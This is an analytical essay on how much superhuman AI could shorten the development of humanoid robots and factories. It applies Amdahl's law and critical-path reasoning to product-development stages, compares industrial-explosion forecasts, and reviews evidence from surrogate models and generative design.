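# How much faster would superhuman AI make the engineering of robots and factories?

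## What would superhuman AI speed up when it designs a robot or a factory?

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work, including engineering. Some researchers expect that such systems, once they also control capable robots, would set off an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows at an accelerating rate once automated factories and robots can build more factories and robots. This growth is usually measured by doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots, or the output of an automated economy, takes to double. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. The note tentatively estimates that the first doubling under AI control would take about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial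 Explosion*, reaches a similar estimate using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other.

Both estimates start from machines and production methods much like today's. Better robots and factories would make the boom faster, but engineers need time to develop them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) considered a sudden, enormous rise in demand for robots while human engineers, managers and factory workers still ran everything. They concluded that output could not grow much above its current trend until new factories opened, which takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If superhuman AI could design the robot and its factory in a fraction of the usual time, the boom might start sooner, and each later generation of machines would follow more quickly.

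The size of that fraction is an open question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people who predict radical new technology within a year or two of superhuman AI assume the main bottleneck is a shortage of brilliant workers, and asks whether it is. The essay recommends picking one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. A humanoid robot suits this exercise well because several companies are trying to take one from prototype to mass production and have published some of what went wrong.

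### From concept to volume production

Hardware firms usually take a new product through a series of builds, each larger and closer to the final product than the last. Embedded Artistry's *Proto Stage [Proto]*, by engineers who learned the process at Apple, sets out the sequence. Instrumental's *NPI*, a handbook from a company that sells manufacturing software, adds typical durations. Both draw mainly on consumer electronics. A humanoid robot has many more moving parts and has to survive larger forces, so its builds probably take longer than the durations in this table.

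| Step | Thinking | Physical work and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | Requirements, choice of mechanism, drawings, simulated loads | Almost none |
| Prototype | Deciding what to build | Making or buying parts; a week or two of assembly |
| Test | Planning tests, tracing the causes of failures | Up to three weeks of reliability tests per build |
| Redesign | Nearly all of it | Altering the temporary moulds |
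| Certification | Test plans and documents | Laboratory tests on near-final units |
| Tooling | Design of moulds and dies | About 12 weeks to make the production tools |
| Supplier orders | Choosing and checking suppliers | Lead time, the wait between ordering a part or machine and receiving it |
| Ramp-up | Tracing defects, adjusting the process | Production trials, often three to six months; then more assembly lines |

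A first prototype run often consists of ten units or fewer, not all of them complete. It ends when the team is reasonably confident that the design is within three major iterations of one fit for mass production. The next build produces the first units that both look and work like the product. If the product is complex, up to about 40% of these units may fail. Engineers then find the causes, revise the drawings and build again. The engineers at Embedded Artistry have rarely worked on a product that needed only one build at this stage. Each round of designing, prototyping, testing and learning from the result is called a design-build-test cycle.

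Some design flaws show up only after long use. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the eleven months that the company's second humanoid model spent at a BMW plant, loading sheet metal onto welding fixtures. Over more than 1,250 hours of operation, the forearm, which was cramped and had little room to shed heat, failed more often than any other hardware. For the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Rearranging the electronics was a thinking task, but the evidence that it was needed came from months of factory work.

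Certification and most tooling come late. Laboratories have to test units close to the ones customers will buy. For its prototype, Figure relied heavily on cutting parts from solid metal with computer-controlled machines, and some parts took more than a week. For the production model, engineers switched to moulding, die-casting and stamping, which now produce parts in under 20 seconds, according to Figure's *BotQ*, an account of the company's first high-volume factory. But the steel moulds have to be made first. Figure also found no established makers of humanoid modules, so it designed its own motors, actuators, sensors, battery pack and electronics. Tesla has the same supply problem with its humanoid, Optimus, which contains roughly 10,000 unique parts, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*.

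Then output has to increase. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the speed of a production ramp is inversely proportionate to the number of new parts and steps, and that almost everything in Optimus is new. Tesla made its first production-quality units that autumn. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reported that Musk then told investors that output would grow slowly and that engineers still had to improve the design for reliability. Because redesign continues after production starts, the order of the table is partly a simplification.

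### Three channels for AI

Superhuman AI could shorten this sequence by speeding up design rounds, reducing the number of failed prototypes, or tuning the production process better. Each would save time in a different part of the schedule, and forecasts that use a single speedup factor tend not to separate them.

The most obvious gain is faster design rounds. An AI system could produce drawings, run simulations, read test data and return a revised design in hours rather than weeks. There are early signs of this with current tools. Oitzman (2026), in *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha*, reports that the London startup Humanoid compared six leg configurations in simulation before building any physical prototype of its walking robot. The company says it went from concept to a working first prototype in seven months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. That figure is the company's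 own and covers only the work up to the prototype, before certification, production tooling and the production ramp-up.

Fewer failed prototypes would save physical time as well as thinking time. A design that passes at the second attempt instead of the fifth removes three rounds of part-making, assembly and testing, and Instrumental estimates that a single unplanned build adds six to nine weeks. To avoid those rounds, the AI has to predict how a real object will behave, including whether an enclosure will change colour after long exposure to heat or bubbles will grow between laminated layers. An engineer who thought a hundred times faster but predicted no better would reach the same failed test sooner.

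Process tuning begins once a line is running. Figure says it raised output from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and that the hardest problems were yield (the share of units that come out good) and the time each operation took. More than 80% of its robots now pass the final tests on the first attempt. The company also found that a larger fleet exposed failures it had never seen in a smaller one, so some of the data any AI would need for tuning can't be collected until the robots have been built.

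Process tuning matters to a forecast of the industrial explosion even if the next robot arrives no sooner, because it raises the output of existing factories. In a simple example from Forethought, a factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new physical capital a year can double the stock in one year, while one that produces half as much needs two. Better tuning shortens this doubling time directly, whereas the other two channels mainly change when a better robot or machine becomes available to copy.

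### Step speedup and project speedup

A step speedup is how many times faster one activity becomes, such as running a simulation. A project speedup is how many times sooner the whole project finishes, from first design to volume production. The two can differ enormously. If a part that took a week on a cutting machine is instead moulded in 20 seconds, making it becomes about 30,000 times faster, assuming the machine ran around the clock, but customers don't receive the robot 30,000 times sooner.

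Suppose a share *p* of a project's time speeds up by a factor *s*, and nothing else changes. The untouched share still takes (1 − *p*) of the original time and the accelerated share now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

**Project speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

The result cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer performance in 1967. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to AI that writes chip designs. If writing the design takes 20% of the time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole job becomes 1.235 times faster. Even instantaneous writing would make it only 1.25 times faster. The 20% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

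The same calculation works for a robot. In an invented example, the project lasts 36 months: 12 for design, 10 for prototypes (five rounds of two months each), 6 for certification, and 8 for tooling and supply. The steps don't overlap, so design takes a third of the total time and *p* is 1/3.

| Change to the invented project | Total duration | Project speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 1x |
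| Design 10 times faster | 25.2 months | 1.43x |
| Design 100 times faster | 24.1 months | 1.49x |
| Instant design | 24 months | 1.5x |
| Design 10 times faster, two prototype rounds instead of five | 19.2 months | 1.9x |

Removing three prototype rounds saves six months, whereas making design a hundred times faster rather than ten times faster saves about one month and might take a very large advance in AI.

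A tenfold speedup would require finishing the whole 36-month project in 3.6 months. A hundredfold speedup would allow about 11 days for the design, every prototype, the certification, the tools and the parts. If certification still took six months and all the other steps took no time, the project would speed up by a factor of six. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the steps AI can speed up take up at least 90% of the original time, and a hundredfold speedup requires at least 99%.

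These results depend on which months count as thinking, and the invented schedule is crude about that because prototype rounds also include a good deal of analysis and redesign. If half of each round were thinking, AI could accelerate 17 months of work instead of 12. Doing that work ten times faster would shorten the project to 20.7 months, making it 1.74 times faster overall, and the most it could gain from any speedup of that work would be about 1.9 times. *Between Spark and Silicon* likewise notes that the accelerated share grows if AI also speeds up specification, debugging and verification. The formula shows that one fast step doesn't necessarily make a project fast, but it still allows for large gains if AI speeds up many steps.

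Physical steps can speed up too. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) suggests that very advanced AI could speed up cognitive research tasks by at most about 100 times and physical ones by at most about 25 times. Its evidence comes from specific and often optimised settings. If both factors applied to the invented project, design would take 0.12 months and everything else 0.96 months, making the whole project 33 times faster. This is surely too generous for a robot, since the physical factor is for carrying out experiments, not cutting steel moulds or waiting for gearboxes. Even with these speedups, physical steps would take up almost nine tenths of the remaining time, and the project would still fall short of the hundredfold target.

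Very fast designers could also do more in the same time, instead of doing the same thing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which finds the same kind of ceiling for AI-assisted work in general, offers this counterpoint, which computer scientists call Gustafson's law. For a robot, this could mean designing it much more thoroughly before the first build, or building several variants at once where a human team would try them one after another. Building variants in parallel helps engineers answer questions they already know to ask, such as which of five seals keeps water out, but it is less useful against a failure that nobody anticipated.

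### Overlapping steps and the critical path

Real projects usually run several steps at once. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the project's minimum duration. Shortening a step off this path does not make the project finish sooner.

Suppose the managers of the invented project order tools and parts on the day certification begins. The six months of certification then overlap with the eight months of tooling and supply, and the total falls from 36 months to 30 without any help from AI. Instant design would cut the total further to 18 months, a speedup of 1.67 compared with 1.5 under the sequential plan, because design makes up more of the shorter schedule. Halving the certification time would not shorten the project, because tooling and supply would still take eight months. Halving tooling and supply would save only two months, because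 certification would still take six.

If the steps overlap, design is ten times faster, and the team builds two rounds of prototypes instead of five, the project takes 13.2 months. That is 2.7 times faster than the original 36-month plan but only 2.3 times faster than the overlapped plan. The lower figure is a fairer measure of what AI would add, because competent teams already overlap their steps.

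Instrumental reports that most consumer-electronics teams order production tools before they finish validating the design, so that the 12 weeks of toolmaking overlap with other work. This causes delays if reliability tests then reveal a serious fault. A team that holds back the tools and adds a build loses six to nine weeks. A team that goes ahead with unproven tools usually loses eight to eleven, because it needs the extra build anyway and also has to modify the tools. An AI that reliably predicted failures would make early orders safer, as well as saving prototype rounds.

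When a robot has thousands of parts, a delay in just one of them may hold up production. Musk said that Optimus production would move only "as fast as the slowest and least lucky component in the entire thing". Fortune reported the remark when Tesla faced a possible wait of six months or more for a Chinese export licence for the rare earths in its motor magnets. Designing the arm faster would not shorten that wait, but designing an arm whose motors don't need the restricted metals might. The formula is too pessimistic here because it treats the physical steps as fixed, when designers partly decide what those steps are. A superhuman designer in a hurry would presumably favour parts that suppliers already make and processes that factories already run, and might accept a somewhat worse robot to save time.

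The invented schedule leaves out the factory, which has its own sequence of steps. Denain and Rivière consider putting up the building less important than setting up the production line inside it, which needs precision equipment that technicians must install and qualify, a working process, and trained staff. AI could plan the layout and much of the process before construction began. Construction can also start while engineers are still working on the robot, in which case the slower of the two determines when production can start. If AI shortened the invented robot project to 13.2 months, a Chinese factory that took nine months to build could be ready in time. A Western factory that took two years would open almost 11 months after the robot was ready, even if construction had started on the first day of the project.

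## What speedup factors do the forecasts assume, and where do the numbers come from?

The best-known forecasts of an industrial explosion make very different assumptions about engineering, and they don't estimate how many times sooner AI would finish a new robot or factory. Binder assumed today's production methods and asked how fast automated industry could copy itself. Researchers at Forethought cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four to allow for better management by AI. In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, superintelligent AI converts industry about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. Other estimates cover only how fast a machine could multiply once it existed, though engineers might need decades to design it.

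The factors in these forecasts are not directly comparable, because one applies to a factory's output and another to the speed of a national mobilisation.

### Growth with today's technology

Binder's calculation uses the US government's input-output tables. The most recent full set covers 402 industries in 2017. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining that smelters need, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder replaces the human workforce with robots and computer chips, which the economy has to manufacture like any other product. He then calculates how fast the whole economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute this maximum rate.

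An imaginary economy with a single industry shows the logic. Suppose that for every $1 of yearly output, the industry uses up 50 cents of its own output as materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and needs 60 cents of equipment in place. That leaves 40 cents for expansion. If *a* stands for materials, *d* for wear and *k* for equipment, all per dollar of yearly output, then:

**Growth rate = (1 − a − d) / k**

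In the example, the growth rate is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67 a year. Growth compounds because new equipment starts producing as soon as it exists. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, so the imaginary economy doubles in just over a year. Binder does the same calculation for hundreds of industries at once, with large tables of numbers in place of *a*, *d* and *k*.

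If technology is held fixed, these numbers never change. A better machine would lower one of them, and a factory that needed half as much equipment for the same output would grow twice as fast. But the formula has no term for how long engineers take to develop a better machine.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind Binder's essay, first treats robot labour as free. A later part includes the cost of that labour, assumes factories run at the rates they could reach in an emergency, and gives each industry its own construction delay. Output then grows at a rate of 0.68 a year, doubling in about 12 months. A simpler version, with a six-month delay for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, gives 0.63 a year, or 13 months.

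Construction delays are more expensive in a fast-growing economy, because the resources tied up in an unfinished factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. At an annual growth rate of *g*, a delay of *t* years multiplies the factory's effective cost by e^(*gt*). At a growth rate of 0.68 a year, a six-month delay makes a factory about 1.4 times as expensive. If the economy doubled every 25 days, the same delay would make the factory more than 150 times as expensive. Better machines therefore can't produce doubling times of a few weeks if factories still take half a year to build.

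Robots are a small part of the total cost in Binder's model, which assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would hardly change. Cheaper robots matter much less in this model than cheaper power stations or machine tools, so it would be a mistake to equate the industrial explosion with better humanoids.

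Binder calls the estimate conservative because the 2017 methods suit human workers at human wages, and AI would presumably invent better ones within a few doublings. However, the annual rate describes an economy that already consists mainly of machines for making machines. He expects total output to take several years to double from today's level. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The doubling time would lengthen to 20 months if people consumed half of the output, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

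Growth could explode without any new technology because an automated economy can manufacture its own workers, even though economists usually credit new ideas for growth in rich countries. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research and development would speed up the transformation but might not cause it on its own. On this view, an industrial explosion doesn't require fast engineering, but the speed of engineering affects how quickly the explosion gathers pace.

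Denain and Rivière also apply no speedup to engineering, but they forecast robot production instead of modelling a whole economy. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production would reach roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If demand then surges, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

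Those limits come from the time needed to open factories and from the supply of precision gears. A cruder method, which extrapolates from wartime production and other sudden rises in demand, gave 10 to 30 million. Neither estimate includes robots building robots, so both describe the start of the boom. They are a good baseline for judging AI's effect, because a forecaster who expects AI to speed up the engineering should be able to explain which limits it would relax.

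### Forethought's factor of two to four

Forethought takes the division from its example of a billion-dollar factory and applies it to all of US manufacturing. In 2022, the sector held $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, so it would need 5.4/2.6 years, or about two years, to double its capital. (The note prints both amounts in billions. This must be a slip, because American manufacturing is a trillion-dollar sector, but it doesn't affect the ratio.)

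This calculation is rougher than Binder's method. It leaves out compounding. If each new machine started work at once, the capital would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and double in about 1.4 years, before subtracting wear. The calculation also leaves out the capital in the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and including it would lengthen the doubling time. Human labour is also treated as free, though Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that.

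Forethought then suggests that highly capable and motivated AI controlling the machines and robots might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That would shorten it from two years to between six and twelve months, which Forethought reports as roughly a year or less.

Forethought bases the factor on the gap between average and excellent performance today. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a standard deviation in performance was about 20% of the average, so a worker three standard deviations above average would produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study implies 1.9 times, and Forethought rounds this to two. Three papers imply that a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm, which Forethought rounds to three. It went up only two standard deviations for firms because AI could quickly improve their planning,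 but would need advanced robots to do the same for their equipment.

Multiplying two by three gives a sixfold cut in doubling time. The researchers thought this was too aggressive because new factories are difficult to build quickly, so they used a factor of two to four instead. They don't give a calculation for the lower range.

The factor therefore measures how much better AI might run existing kinds of factories. It covers gains from process tuning, but not from better robots or shorter development projects.

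Even as an estimate of process tuning, it depends on a loose inference. Forethought's calculation requires output per dollar of equipment, but the worker studies measure output per person. On a line where an oven or a press sets the pace, a worker who is twice as fast will mostly wait longer. The gap between firms is probably a better guide, because a well-run plant has fewer stoppages and rejects. But some of that gap presumably comes from better machines and suppliers, which a new manager can't get by giving better instructions.

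The factor may also be too low. Superhuman AI could outperform the best human worker, and some measures show a much wider range of human performance. Forethought cites a study that valued performance in dollars and found that workers one, two and three standard deviations up were 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median. If manual work has a similar range, then assuming that individual workers become twice as productive is far too cautious. However, studies of manual work usually find a narrower range, and the widest gaps tend to appear in elite intellectual jobs.

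As a check, Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, for three times the hours, and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought raises the estimated doubling time from five months to between one and two years, for two reasons. Doubling in five months would require builders to put up new factories in weeks, when they currently take a year or two. The factories would also cost more per robot. If owners normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years but the robot stock doubles in one, the factory cost per robot is about ten times as high. Forethought then accounts for AI replacing the paid engineers and managers, which might halve the cost of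 making a robot, and lowers the estimate to about a year or less.

The two methods agree, but neither is precise, and the researchers put less weight on the second. In the main text, they give a first doubling time on the order of a year, but in the appendix they conclude that it is probably "on the order of a few years". These estimates differ by about as much as the whole AI factor.

Forethought also gives a factor of about ten for an earlier stage, before capable robots exist, when AI directs human workers by watching them through sensors and giving advice in real time. This factor doesn't measure how much faster engineering becomes. It combines three gains. Individual workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and people who move from office jobs into manual work double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives twelve, which Forethought reports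 as about ten.

The tenfold gain is a one-time rise in total physical output, not a tenfold increase in its growth rate or in the speed at which engineers finish a robot. It is less conservative than the estimate of doubling time because it uses the full sixfold gain from workers and firms, even though ten times the output would need far more materials and equipment. The assumed doubling of the workforce is also doubtful, at least worldwide, because manual workers already greatly outnumber office workers.

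### AI 2027's factor of five

AI 2027 assumes that factories switch to making robots about five times faster than car factories switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. In the scenario, superintelligent AI takes over the planning of special economic zones in the United States and China in 2028. Governments waive regulations inside the zones, and investors put in trillions of dollars. The AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct human workers in "every detail of factory construction". The workers convert existing plants to make robots, which then help to build better factories.

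Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, call the number "a reasonable guess" at what a million superintelligences could achieve after accounting for bottlenecks, and say they are very uncertain. The number doesn't come from a calculation. The AI in the scenario thinks much faster than the factories change. By mid-2028 its copies run at an assumed average of 200 times human speed, which fits a century of thinking into six months.

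Making thinking 200 times faster could make a wartime conversion about five times faster. The formula for project speedup gives a factor of 4.9 if thinking took 80% of the time and everything else stayed the same. But 80% seems high for a process that involved so much rebuilding of plants and rerouting of materials. If the true share was 50%, faster thinking alone would less than double the overall speed. A factor of five would then also require faster physical work, or a different plan that needed less of it. AI 2027 assumes some of both, since its AI manages the workers closely and designs robots that are cheaper to make.

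For the growth that follows, AI 2027 compares the robot economy to a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. If the plant weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons and produces its own weight in cars in under five months. The comparison is generous because it leaves out the steel mills, battery plants and parts makers that supply the factory, and because the plant makes cars rather than the presses and welding machines a second factory would need. The scenario assumes slower growth, with the zones doubling in about a year if they had to rely on themselves, and somewhat faster because they can trade with the rest of the economy.

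By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030. They start from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, so their range would take a 25- to 50-fold increase in 36 months. Reaching 12 million a year by the end of 2028 from the same starting point would take a 60-fold increase in 12 months.

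The two forecasts don't count the same machines, though. AI 2027 refers to a variety of robots without giving the mix, while these projections from Denain and Rivière cover only humanoids. Factories around the world already made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. A million robots a month would be unremarkable if most were that simple, but extraordinary if all were humanoids. AI 2027 also differs from the projections in putting superintelligence in charge, and the effect it attributes to superintelligence explains some of the gap.

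Another round number, a factor of ten, comes from an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as predicting a century of technological progress in a decade. Their summary refers to technology in general, so the prediction could be correct even if robots and factories improved much more slowly than software or medicine.

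### Designs that might take decades to reach

A different approach is to skip the development process and look at what a finished technology could do. Binder's study of energy production does this in the most detail. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances" and asks how long a power system would take to produce the energy needed to build another one like it, which is its energy payback time. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day has an energy payback time of ten days, and an economy that ran on such panels could not grow by more than about a tenth per day.

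Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to build them. Most of the material in a panel protects it for decades outdoors, which is pointless in an economy that would replace or outgrow it within months. Binder therefore designs a system to last for one year. The panel is a thin plastic film, with light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick, that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. Batteries made mostly of iron store power for the night. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After adding construction delays and the energy needed to build the factories, he finds that the system could double in 16 days, with other versions ranging from 9 to 23 days.

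This would not make the whole economy double in weeks. In Binder's model of present-day industry, making all energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much if they improved similarly. But robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics, so he leaves open whether their production could grow as fast.

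The study also doesn't estimate how long AI would need to develop the power system. Some of the system's parts are far from ready. One battery catalyst has to last a year in service, or about 8,800 hours, but researchers have only demonstrated it for hundreds of hours. An AI might find a better catalyst by thinking, but someone would still have to test whether it lasts.

This omission matters more the larger the project speedup is. Suppose the design would take 20 years of ordinary engineering, and the economy doubles every year with existing technology. If AI made the work twice as fast, the design would arrive after ten years, when the economy was already about a thousand times larger. With a tenfold speedup, it would arrive after two years, when the economy had doubled twice. With a hundredfold speedup, it would arrive in about ten weeks, before the first doubling was complete. A forecaster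 who expects a speedup of two can therefore mostly ignore advanced designs when predicting the first few years, but one who expects a speedup of a hundred should probably base the forecast on them.

Comparisons with living things also give no estimate of development time, unless one counts the very long time that evolution took. Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and suggests that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI 2027 describes a hypothetical engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Epoch AI accepts such cases as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about AI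 because choosing a different organism gives a different answer.

Forethought describes a route from present-day robots to much faster growth in which production, rather than design work, sets the pace. Costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, and based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the doubling time would fall below a week in about six years. This would take two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and almost ten if it doubled after every five. These estimates ignore construction delays and shortages. They also assume that AI learns no more from each robot than human engineers do, which some critics dispute.

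### The missing estimates of development time

Several readers of Forethought's note thought it underrated superintelligence. One objected to using animals as a limit on how fast robots could multiply, arguing that evolution didn't select for the fastest possible growth. On this view, a fruit fly's growth rate is a lower bound on what is possible, and a superintelligence could probably design something better. Others expected post-superintelligence factories to look nothing like today's, or thought that AI might go straight to molecular machinery and make humanoid robots largely irrelevant.

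The point about animals seems right, and Forethought's figure of days or weeks is better read as a speed nature has already reached than as a limit. Factories designed without human workers in mind would probably also need less space and equipment. But these objections are about how good the final technology could be. They don't show that AI would reach it in a month instead of ten years, and a forecast of the first robot-built factories depends much more on how long AI takes to get there.

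Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that almost nobody works out how long advanced AI would need to develop a specific technology. Forecasters have studied how capable AI might become and how it might affect economic growth, but we can't tell from a growth rate when a particular machine will exist. The only public example Epoch AI could think of that came close was Binder's energy study, which specifies a design and a growth rate but no development time.

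Epoch AI gives the historical example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. His calculation was correct and useful, but nobody could have predicted the delay from it alone, because the delay also depended on how many people worked on rockets, how much money they had, and how many test vehicles failed.

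Epoch AI argues that even if superintelligence is too unpredictable for this kind of estimate, researchers could first ask whether a billion AIs that each match top human experts could develop the technology within a few years. If so, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. If not, the analysis would at least identify which steps a smarter AI would have to avoid or speed up. For a robot, that means estimating separately how much time AI could save on design, prototypes, testing and supply. None of the factors below does this.

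| Forecast | Date | Factor | What it multiplies | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | August 2026 | None; technology fixed | Nothing; output doubles roughly every year | 2017 US input-output tables |
| Denain and Rivière | April 2026 | None; human engineers | Nothing; 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by end-2030 clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible | Factory construction times, component supply, past surges in demand |
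| Forethought, robot doubling time | May 2025 | 2 to 4 | Speed at which physical capital doubles | Gaps between average and best workers (2x) and firms (3x), reduced by judgement |
| Forethought, AI-directed human labour | May 2025 | About 10 | Total physical output, once | The same gaps, plus twice as many manual workers |
| AI 2027, industrial conversion | April 2025 | About 5 | Speed of conversion compared with the Second World War | A guess that allows for bottlenecks |
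| AI 2027, thinking speed | April 2025 | 200 | Speed at which AI reads, writes and thinks | An assumption of the scenario |
| Amodei, as summarised by Kokotajlo and Lifland | 2024 | About 10 | Technological progress in general | A century of progress in a decade |
| Binder's energy study | 2026 | None; advanced design taken as given | Nothing; power systems could double in weeks | Material and energy needs of a design that allows for decades of engineering |

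## How much faster does AI make engineering design today?

None of the factors in these forecasts comes from measuring what AI already does for engineers. Current tools complete some design steps thousands of times faster than older methods. Evidence on whole projects is much scarcer, and the best of it comes from software rather than machines.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. To predict the drag of a new car, engineers normally use software that divides the surrounding air into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid flow across them. One run can take hours. To build a surrogate, engineers run this simulation on hundreds or thousands of shapes, then train a neural network to predict the results from the shape alone. They test the network on shapes left out of the training. The trained network can assess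 a new shape in milliseconds or seconds.

*Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate that IBM developed with the race-car maker Dallara, using 625 simulations of a Le Mans-type car. In one test, the surrogate calculated drag and downforce across a range of angles for the rear diffuser, a part of the underbody that helps hold the car to the track. This took seconds on a single graphics chip. Ordinary simulations would have needed tens of thousands of core-hours (hours of work by one processor core).

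The surrogate's average error was 0.6% for drag and 0.7% for downforce. Dallara had set two accuracy thresholds in advance, one for exploring early concepts and a stricter one for replacing some simulations. The surrogate met the first threshold on all 20 parts of the car and the stricter one on 18. However, the thresholds are confidential, and the developers tested their own product.

A complete design study speeds up less than a single prediction because the training simulations also take computing time. Suppose a team runs *n* slow simulations to train a surrogate and then uses it to assess *N* designs. If the surrogate's own running time is negligible, then:

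**Speedup in simulation work ≈ N / n**

With 400 training simulations, the team must evaluate 400 designs to break even and 4,000 for a tenfold gain. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues write in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026) that car designers evaluate hundreds of shapes before settling on one. A surrogate trained from scratch would therefore save little computing on its first car. It could still save calendar time, because the training simulations can all run at once, whereas engineers often wait for one result before choosing the next shape. Later projects could also reuse the surrogate if their shapes were similar enough.

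Surrogates can be much less accurate on designs unlike those they were trained on. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven surrogates on more than 8,000 simulated cars, which had taken over three million processor-hours to produce. Training each surrogate took less than a few hundred hours on graphics chips. The most accurate ones took about 30 milliseconds per prediction and predicted the pressure on the car's surface with an error of roughly 14 to 15%. (Errors in pressure partly cancel out when engineers add up the pressures to get drag, so this figure isn't comparable with Dallara's 0.6%.) When the researchers left one or two body types out of the training and tested two of the surrogates on those, the error ranged from 17% to 50%.

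In a harder test, Nerrise and colleagues at Siemens applied surrogates trained on one family of cars to four unrelated sets of vehicles and simplified car bodies. The pressure error of one leading surrogate rose from 4% to between 73% and 104%. A model that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have an error of 100%. The new sets also differed in scale, airspeed and simulation software, so unfamiliar shapes were only part of the reason for the increase.

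Training this surrogate further on ten simulations from each new set reduced its error to between 10% and 26%. But across all five surrogates, versions with the earlier training beat versions trained from scratch on the same ten simulations in only 17 of 40 comparisons. The further training also tended to make surrogates worse at predicting the original cars, although Nerrise and colleagues prevented most of this by mixing in old simulations.

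These results suggest that surrogates give the largest speedup when engineers refine a familiar kind of machine. If a forecast relies on radically new designs, the same gain may not apply, because the AI would probably need to run many slow simulations of those designs first.

Nerrise and colleagues also cite an October 2025 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the chips that many surrogates run on. In the title, NVIDIA claims that AI physics accelerates engineering "by 500x". That speedup is believable for a simulation, but a whole project could finish 500 times sooner only if the steps that AI speeds up originally took at least 99.8% of the project's time.

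### Generative design

In generative design, an engineer specifies the loads and limits for a part, and software searches for shapes that satisfy them. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses it to design brackets and mounts for space missions, in a process he calls Evolved Structures. A specialist first marks where the part connects to the spacecraft, where the bolts go and which spaces must stay clear. The software then generates a shape, checks it against the requirements and the limits of the manufacturing method, and improves it.

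On a NASA podcast quoted in Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, McClelland said that human designers and analysts might complete one iteration every week or two, while the AI completes about one a minute. A week has 10,080 minutes, so each iteration is at least 10,000 times faster in calendar time. According to McClelland (2022), the process can take as little as two hours to produce a design that is ready to fabricate.

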